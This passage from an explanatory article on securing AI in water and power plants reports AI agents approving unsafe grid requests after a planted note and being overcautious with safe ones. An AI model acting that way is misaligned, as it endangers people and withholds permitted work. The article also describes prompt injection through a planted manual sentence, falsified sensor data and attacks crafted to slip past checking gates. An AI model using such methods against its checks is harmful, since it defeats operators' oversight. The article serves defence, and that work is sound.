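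- Altered inputs that need no break-in. Eleven respondents to the 2022 survey dismissed evasion because they thought an attacker couldn't reach the inputs, and the engineer whose models answered queries over the internet made the same mistake.
- Insiders who handle the training data. "No data access" was the most common reason for dismissing poisoning in that survey, which also recorded the sabotage by labelling staff.
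- Equipment that someone else makes. Nobody in 2020 chose attacks through physical objects, though few of those organisations had cars or drones to worry about. The developers of the eye-disease detector overlooked the camera that supplied its images.
- Poisoning that is slower than the monitoring. None of the 21 people in the Upwork interviews monitored a model for attacks, and the monthly comparison that one of them made for drift would miss this kind.

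## How can a process stay safe when its model has been fooled?

Suppose one of these overlooked attacks works, and a model at the imaginary water works gives the answer the attacker wants. The harm depends on what the rest of the plant does with that answer. Safety engineers think about pumps and valves the same way. They assume that each one will fail one day and design the plant to stay safe when it does.

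The table lists five safeguards that work on this principle. None of them makes the model harder to fool.

| Safeguard | An attack it stops | An attack it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limits outside the model | A corrupted dosing model recommends a dangerous overdose | The dose is within the limits but wrong for today's river |
| Independent sensors | An intruder falsifies the chlorine reading on one PLC | The intruder reaches something that both sensors depend on |
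| One-way data flow | An intruder on the detector's server edits the historian or moves on to the PLCs | Someone falsifies the readings before they leave the plant network |
| Human approval | A planted sentence in a manual leads to an order to remove the chlorine sensor | The operator sees the same false reading as the model, or is too busy to check |
| Conventional control as a fallback | Staff know that a model is corrupted or unavailable | Nobody has noticed the attack |

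### Limits the model can't change

CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to set safe operating bounds for their equipment. Where a model changes the controls directly, they also recommend thresholds at which a person has to step in.

It is hard to choose a limit that stays safe when conditions change. Suppose the plant treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour, and its engineers never want more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so they program the PLC to cap the dosing pump at 400 grams an hour. At night the flow drops to 20 cubic metres an hour, and 400 grams an hour would give 20 milligrams per litre. The PLC therefore has to calculate the limit from the flow, which means an attacker who falsifies the flow meter's reading can raise the limit.

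A limit built into the equipment is harder to attack. If the daytime pump is too small to deliver more than 400 grams an hour, an intruder cannot make it exceed that rate, even by taking over every computer in the plant. A second, smaller pump could set a lower limit at night.

Limits are less useful against a dose that is too low. In the earlier example, a false sensor reading made a flooded river look calm, and the PLC accepted 20 milligrams of coagulant per litre when the water needed 60. The engineers could let the dose rise quickly but fall by only 5 milligrams per litre each hour, because too little coagulant is usually the greater danger. A drop from 60 to 20 would then take eight hours, long enough for a new shift to check it. But this limit doesn't help if the dose is already 20 when the flood arrives and the model fails to raise it.

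### Readings that don't share a weak point

CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check a model's output against other instruments, such as vibration or temperature sensors, and against their own senses. At the water works, the obvious check is to test the chlorine by hand, and it matters how often staff do this.

The treated-water tank in the earlier example holds 1,500 cubic metres when it is 3 metres deep. If the town draws 300 cubic metres an hour, the last properly disinfected water leaves about five hours after an attacker stops the chlorine pump, or sooner if the water in the tank mixes. With one hand test a day, the attack could last 24 hours before anyone noticed, and the town would receive badly disinfected water for about 19 of those hours. A test every four hours would leave roughly an hour to react.

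An automatic analyser could test more often than that. To establish that it is independent, an engineer has to check everything it shares with the first one. Two probes may use different PLCs but send their readings through the same SCADA server, or depend on the same supplier's calibration software. An analyser at the far end of the town's pipes, with its own phone connection and an alarm that rings in the control room, shares much less, but its warning comes later because the water has to get there first.

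### Data that flows only outwards

A model can receive the plant data it needs without access to the control network. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network sends data out and no outside system has a standing connection to it. Some plants enforce this with a data diode, a device that carries signals in only one direction.

At the water works, the historian could send a copy of each reading to a second database in the office network, and the detector would read only the copy. An intruder who took over the detector's server could then corrupt the copy but not the original records or the PLCs. Nor could an intruder get into the control network through the supplier's cloud or with a stolen office password.

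The arrangement has drawbacks. The dosing model can no longer put its recommendation into SCADA, so an operator has to read it from one screen and type it into another. The copy is easier to steal than the original, and an attacker can use it to train an imitation of the detector. If someone falsifies the readings at a PLC, the one-way link still transmits the false values. The link also doesn't prevent prompt injection, since the assistant and its manuals are already in the office network.

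### Approval by a tired operator

Human approval helps most when the person knows something the model doesn't. A technician who gets an order to remove the only chlorine sensor can phone the manufacturer, using a number that didn't come from the manual. An operator who approves a coagulant dose after looking at the same false sensor reading the model used adds almost no protection.

Too many alarms can also make operators less careful about what they approve. CISA and its partners ask operators to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real events. The detector that Erba and colleagues tested on a running testbed gave about seven false alarms a day. In a plant with one real fault a month, that would be about 210 false alarms for every real one. An attacker could make this worse by causing harmless alarms for a week before the real attack.

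The remedy is to ask for approval less often but require a more thorough check each time. Water engineers can choose a coagulant dose with a jar test, stirring samples of river water with different doses to see which one clears. This takes too long for every recommendation, so the plant needs a rule for when to do it. A rule based on the river sensor would fail in the flood example, because the sensor shows a calm river, but a rainfall forecast from the weather service would still prompt the test.

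### Going back to conventional control

CISA and its partners advise plants to decide in advance how poorly a model must perform before they stop using it, and to write the steps for bypassing it into their safety and incident procedures. The fallback at the water works could be a fixed chlorine dose multiplied by the flow. It should not depend on the suspect sensor, or the PLC will keep adjusting the dose to match a false reading, as it would without a model.

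Many critical processes can't simply stop. A factory can switch off a robot arm, but if a water works shuts off its pumps, its tank runs out in about five hours, leaving the hospital and the fire hydrants without water. Staff therefore need to be able to run the plant by hand, and they lose that skill if they never use it. Running the plant without its models for a day every few months would keep them in practice.

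An attacker may also want to force the plant onto its fallback. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the cyber agencies of five countries warned in October 2026 about "denial-of-tokens" attacks, in which someone uses up an organisation's allowance with an AI provider to lock out its staff. The agencies advised operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready. Losing the maintenance assistant would be a nuisance, because technicians can still read the manuals, but losing a rented model that controls part of a plant would be more serious.

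### TwinGridShield

Grid operators are experimenting with language-model agents that propose commands, such as disconnecting a power line. Following the same principle, a separate program between the agent and the equipment can check what each command would do. Rafy built one that works in four steps (*TwinGridShield*, 2026).

1. The agent can propose only four things: changing a generator's output, disconnecting a line, cutting off some customers' supply, or doing nothing.
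2. The program checks that the command names real equipment and uses allowed values.
3. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the new power flows, using the same kind of simplified linear equations that Liu and colleagues attacked in 2009.
4. It releases the command only if the grid stays in one piece, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and the cuts to customers stay within a set budget.

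If a command fails the check, the program sends nothing to the equipment, lists the rules the command would have broken and passes the case to a person. The agent has no password for the equipment, so it can't bypass the check. The program doesn't use the text that led to the command, so clever wording can't help an attacker get a command past the check.

Rafy tested the program on a standard simulated grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. The commands were chosen at random, not by a language model. In the 500 trials that represented an attack, Rafy set the probability of an unsafe command to 84%, and 421 of the commands were unsafe.

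| Protection | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check that the command has the right format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

TwinGridShield also refused none of the safe commands, and the check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases. But the perfect score is close to guaranteed, because Rafy used the same equations and limits to decide which commands were unsafe. The score shows that the program applies its rules correctly.

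The more informative test gave the program wrong information. When the true demand at each point differed from the measured demand by up to 20%, the program accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When every line could carry 20% less than the limit the program used, it accepted 30.1%. Even when the lines could carry only 5% less, it accepted 10.2%.

The doctored equipment sheet in the earlier example, which raised a line's rating from 400 to 500 megawatts, created this same 20% gap, but for one line instead of all of them. An attacker who can edit the records a program relies on doesn't need to get past the program. Rafy suggests building in a safety margin, which would mean refusing some safe commands.

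### A gate with its own evidence

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) examined this weakness in a simulated neighbourhood power grid with 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. The operator sometimes limits how much power the solar units send out, because too much raises the voltage in nearby homes. An agent asks to relax those limits, and a program called a gate checks whether the voltage would stay within 5% of its normal value.

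An ordinary gate takes the current voltages from the operator's state estimate, adds the rise the request would cause, and compares the result with the limit. It also runs the usual tests for bad data. Much of the estimate comes from reports the solar units send through their manufacturers' cloud services, and this part of the grid has few other instruments to check them against.

Suppose homes normally get 120 volts, so the limit is 126. The true voltage at one house is 124.9, and the request would raise it by 1.5 to an unsafe 126.4. An attacker who controls the solar reports shifts the estimate to 124.2, so the gate calculates 125.7 and approves the request. In Xia's tests, the most heavily altered voltage report typically changed by only about half a percent, as in this example, and the bad-data tests hardly reacted.

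Xia's gate reads up to four smart meters near the solar units in question, whose readings arrive by a route that the attacker doesn't control. The gate adds the predicted voltage rise directly to each meter's reading, so in the example it gets 126.4 and refuses the request. If the request looks safe at every meter, the gate tries a quarter or half of it and checks that the voltage rises by about as much as the grid model predicted. If any check fails, the request goes to a person.

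The table covers 1,654 simulated requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. The middle column gives results under the attack on the solar reports, and the last column gives them without any attack.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
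| The same gate, which also asks the solar units for fresh readings | 94% | 3% |
| Xia's gate | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin alone is a poor defence here, because an attacker who knows its size can aim just inside it. Querying the solar units again fails because the attacker sends the same false values. The meter check's refusal of 22% of safe requests is a drawback, but those requests were all within 1% of the limit, and Xia notes that the check almost never refuses a request further from the limit.

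The gate worked better when it used the meter readings directly than when it used a state estimate that included them. When Xia added the same four readings to the state estimate, the false solar reports outweighed them, and the estimate moved only about a sixth of the way back to the truth. With both gates set to refuse about the same share of safe requests, the gate using this estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the gate using the meters directly approved 8%.

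Xia then designed attacks against the new gate. The grid model used the output that each unit reported to calculate how much more power the unit could send. When an attacker reported an output near the maximum, the model predicted almost no rise in voltage, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia fixed this by basing the calculation on the limits that the operator had set. After that, the best attack still got 20% of unsafe requests past the gate, but nearly all of them would have exceeded the voltage limit only slightly.

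The gate is less effective when the operator's records contain accidental errors. Homes and solar units connect to one of three wires, and if the records name the wrong one, both the grid model and the meter readings mislead the gate. In those cases, the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate. All these results come from a simulation of one network, and Xia's attacker searched only a fixed set of methods.

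### Why agreement between models proves little

Requiring several models to agree before acting helps protect a plant only if their mistakes have separate causes. If three models read the same false voltage report, they can all do the arithmetic correctly and still give the same unsafe answer. Similarly, a second chlorine probe adds little if it reports through the same PLC as the first.

The panel of different models that Lee and colleagues proposed for the simulated control room can help when an impostor's message persuades one model and not the others, but it can't reveal a false reading that every member accepts. Even separately developed systems are less independent than people expect. Xia cites an experiment from the 1980s in which separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance.

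Xia also ran the test with three Claude models as the agents, with partly reassuring results. Without any gate, the agents read the smart meters in 89% to 100% of runs, although they weren't required to. When the solar reports were false, none of them approved an unsafe request in full. They were right because they checked other evidence, which a second model reading only the same estimate would not have done.

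But when a note in the data claimed that verification wasn't required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests out of 29 without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The gate blocked all three. The agents were also overcautious with safe requests, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power they could have.

In a later test, Xia gave two of the models the gate as an optional tool. They used it in 93% and 100% of runs, and making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of unsafe actions, because the gate had wrongly approved nearly all of the remaining ones. For careful models, the gate's accuracy mattered more than whether they had to use it. But a plant can't count on its model staying careful after an update or another planted note, so a compulsory check is still safer.

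At the water works, a second language model that reviewed the false work order would probably find the same planted sentence in the manual and agree with the first model. A program that refused any order to remove a plant's only chlorine sensor would not need to read the manual, so the planted sentence could not affect it.

### What the agencies recommend

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners advise plants to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established tool would do the job. If AI is the better choice, the agencies want staff to test it away from the running plant, keep records of its inputs and outputs, and give it its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's. They hold people, not AI tools, responsible for safety.

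The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They doubt the models' reliability even when there is no attacker, so better resistance to prompt injection would not remove their objection.

A plant has to work out which decisions affect safety. Few managers would let a chatbot set the chlorine dose. A work order to remove a sensor looks like routine maintenance, but removing the sensor takes away the plant's main warning of a dosing fault. The assistant could still find the manual page and draft the order, but a person should decide whether to remove the sensor.

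In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Several of their other recommendations apply directly to the maintenance assistant:

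- The plant's own staff or the system's designers decide which actions need human approval. The agent doesn't.
- An agent that is unsure stops and passes the matter to a person.
- Separate agents read documents and take actions, with strict limits on what one can hand to the other.
- Agents get passwords that expire when the job is done, and they can't alter the logs.

In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates has wide permission to change files. An insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The insider didn't need to break into anything, and a filter for suspicious wording might well have let the request through.

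The advice on approval is less convincing. The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person join them when the stakes are high. Xia's results suggest also requiring that at least one approver have evidence the others don't. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies do recommend checking critical outputs against multiple sources, but a plant that followed only the approval advice would gain little protection against falsified data.

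Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that the American agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency also published ten voluntary practices in October on how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents in which AI agents go wrong.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection, though an injected sentence could count as an input designed to make the model err.

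Article 15 also allows providers to achieve robustness through measures outside the model, such as backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must guard against its faulty outputs corrupting its later inputs. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, but a water company that builds a detector for its own use can be one too.

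None of this yet binds a plant's supplier. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The date is now 2 December 2027 for systems in critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. The lawmakers' reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

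Existing products get even longer to comply. A supplier that lawfully sells the first unit of a detector in November 2027 can still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Act treats systems meant for public authorities separately, which may matter to a town that owns its water works. The regulation's explanation of this grace period doesn't make clear whether monthly retraining could count as a change of design. A supplier might lose the exemption by making a detector more resistant to poisoning.

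### Which models count as high-risk

The Act lists several uses of AI as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system in one of these areas therefore falls under the entry only if it counts as a safety component.

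Under the July regulation's new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The lawmakers explain that a system meant only to assist users, improve performance or automate a task doesn't have a safety purpose.

Recital 55 of the original Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component, but excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The new definition contains no such exception, so the exclusion depends on the recital. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. Courts use them to interpret it, but they don't create rules of their own.

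For the three models at the water works, the likely results are as follows.

| Model | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector sold to warn of unsafe water | Yes | Its purpose is to protect health |
| The same detector sold only to spot intruders | No | Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Dosing model | Arguable | Its purpose is to optimise the dose, but a wrong dose can endanger health |
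| Maintenance assistant | Probably not | It helps staff and has no safety purpose, though a false work order can remove a safeguard |

The first two rows may describe the same software. A supplier could avoid Article 15 by describing its detector purely as a security product, even if operators relied on it to notice a failing chlorine pump, though other EU cybersecurity laws might still apply. A detector sold for both security and fault detection would not fit the exception, because it is not "solely" for cybersecurity.

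Having an operator approve each dose would not take the dosing model off the list. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk, because only its intended purpose counts. But the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

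### Standards that exist and standards that don't

To prove it has met Article 15, a supplier needs an agreed way to measure "appropriate". The harmonised standards meant to provide one are among those running late. A supplier that followed them would also be presumed to comply.

CISA and its partners also point to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) that cover part of this topic. TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, TR 104 128 is a guide to AI security, and TR 104 048 covers the security of the data supply chain, where poisoning happens. ETSI has since issued the baseline as a European Standard, EN 304 223, and the Australian Signals Directorate links to that version. Being a European Standard doesn't by itself make it a harmonised standard for the AI Act.

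In the United States, a water company has to combine guidance from four NIST documents itself. The OT guide (SP 800-82) covers control systems, the taxonomy (AI 100-2) covers attacks on models, and the AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation identifies and manages the risks of AI in general. Zero Trust Architecture (SP 800-207) describes networks that check every request, wherever it comes from. NIST has also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI* (2026).

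The largest gap is between AI standards and physical safety standards. CISA and its partners found that international AI standards mostly assume an office IT system, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. They also consider it unresolved whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe standards for AI agents as immature and the methods for testing agents' security as still developing. Neither group sets a figure for how much falsified data a detector should withstand, or specifies how separate a checker's evidence must be from the evidence used by the model it checks.

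Until someone fills those gaps, a plant has to put its requirements into its contracts. CISA and its partners suggest asking for a list of the software inside the product, the right to switch off its AI features, and notice if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. The water works could also ask the supplier to falsify the chlorine reading in a copy of the plant's data, run the detector and the dosing model on it, and show the operators which other reading would have revealed the attack.
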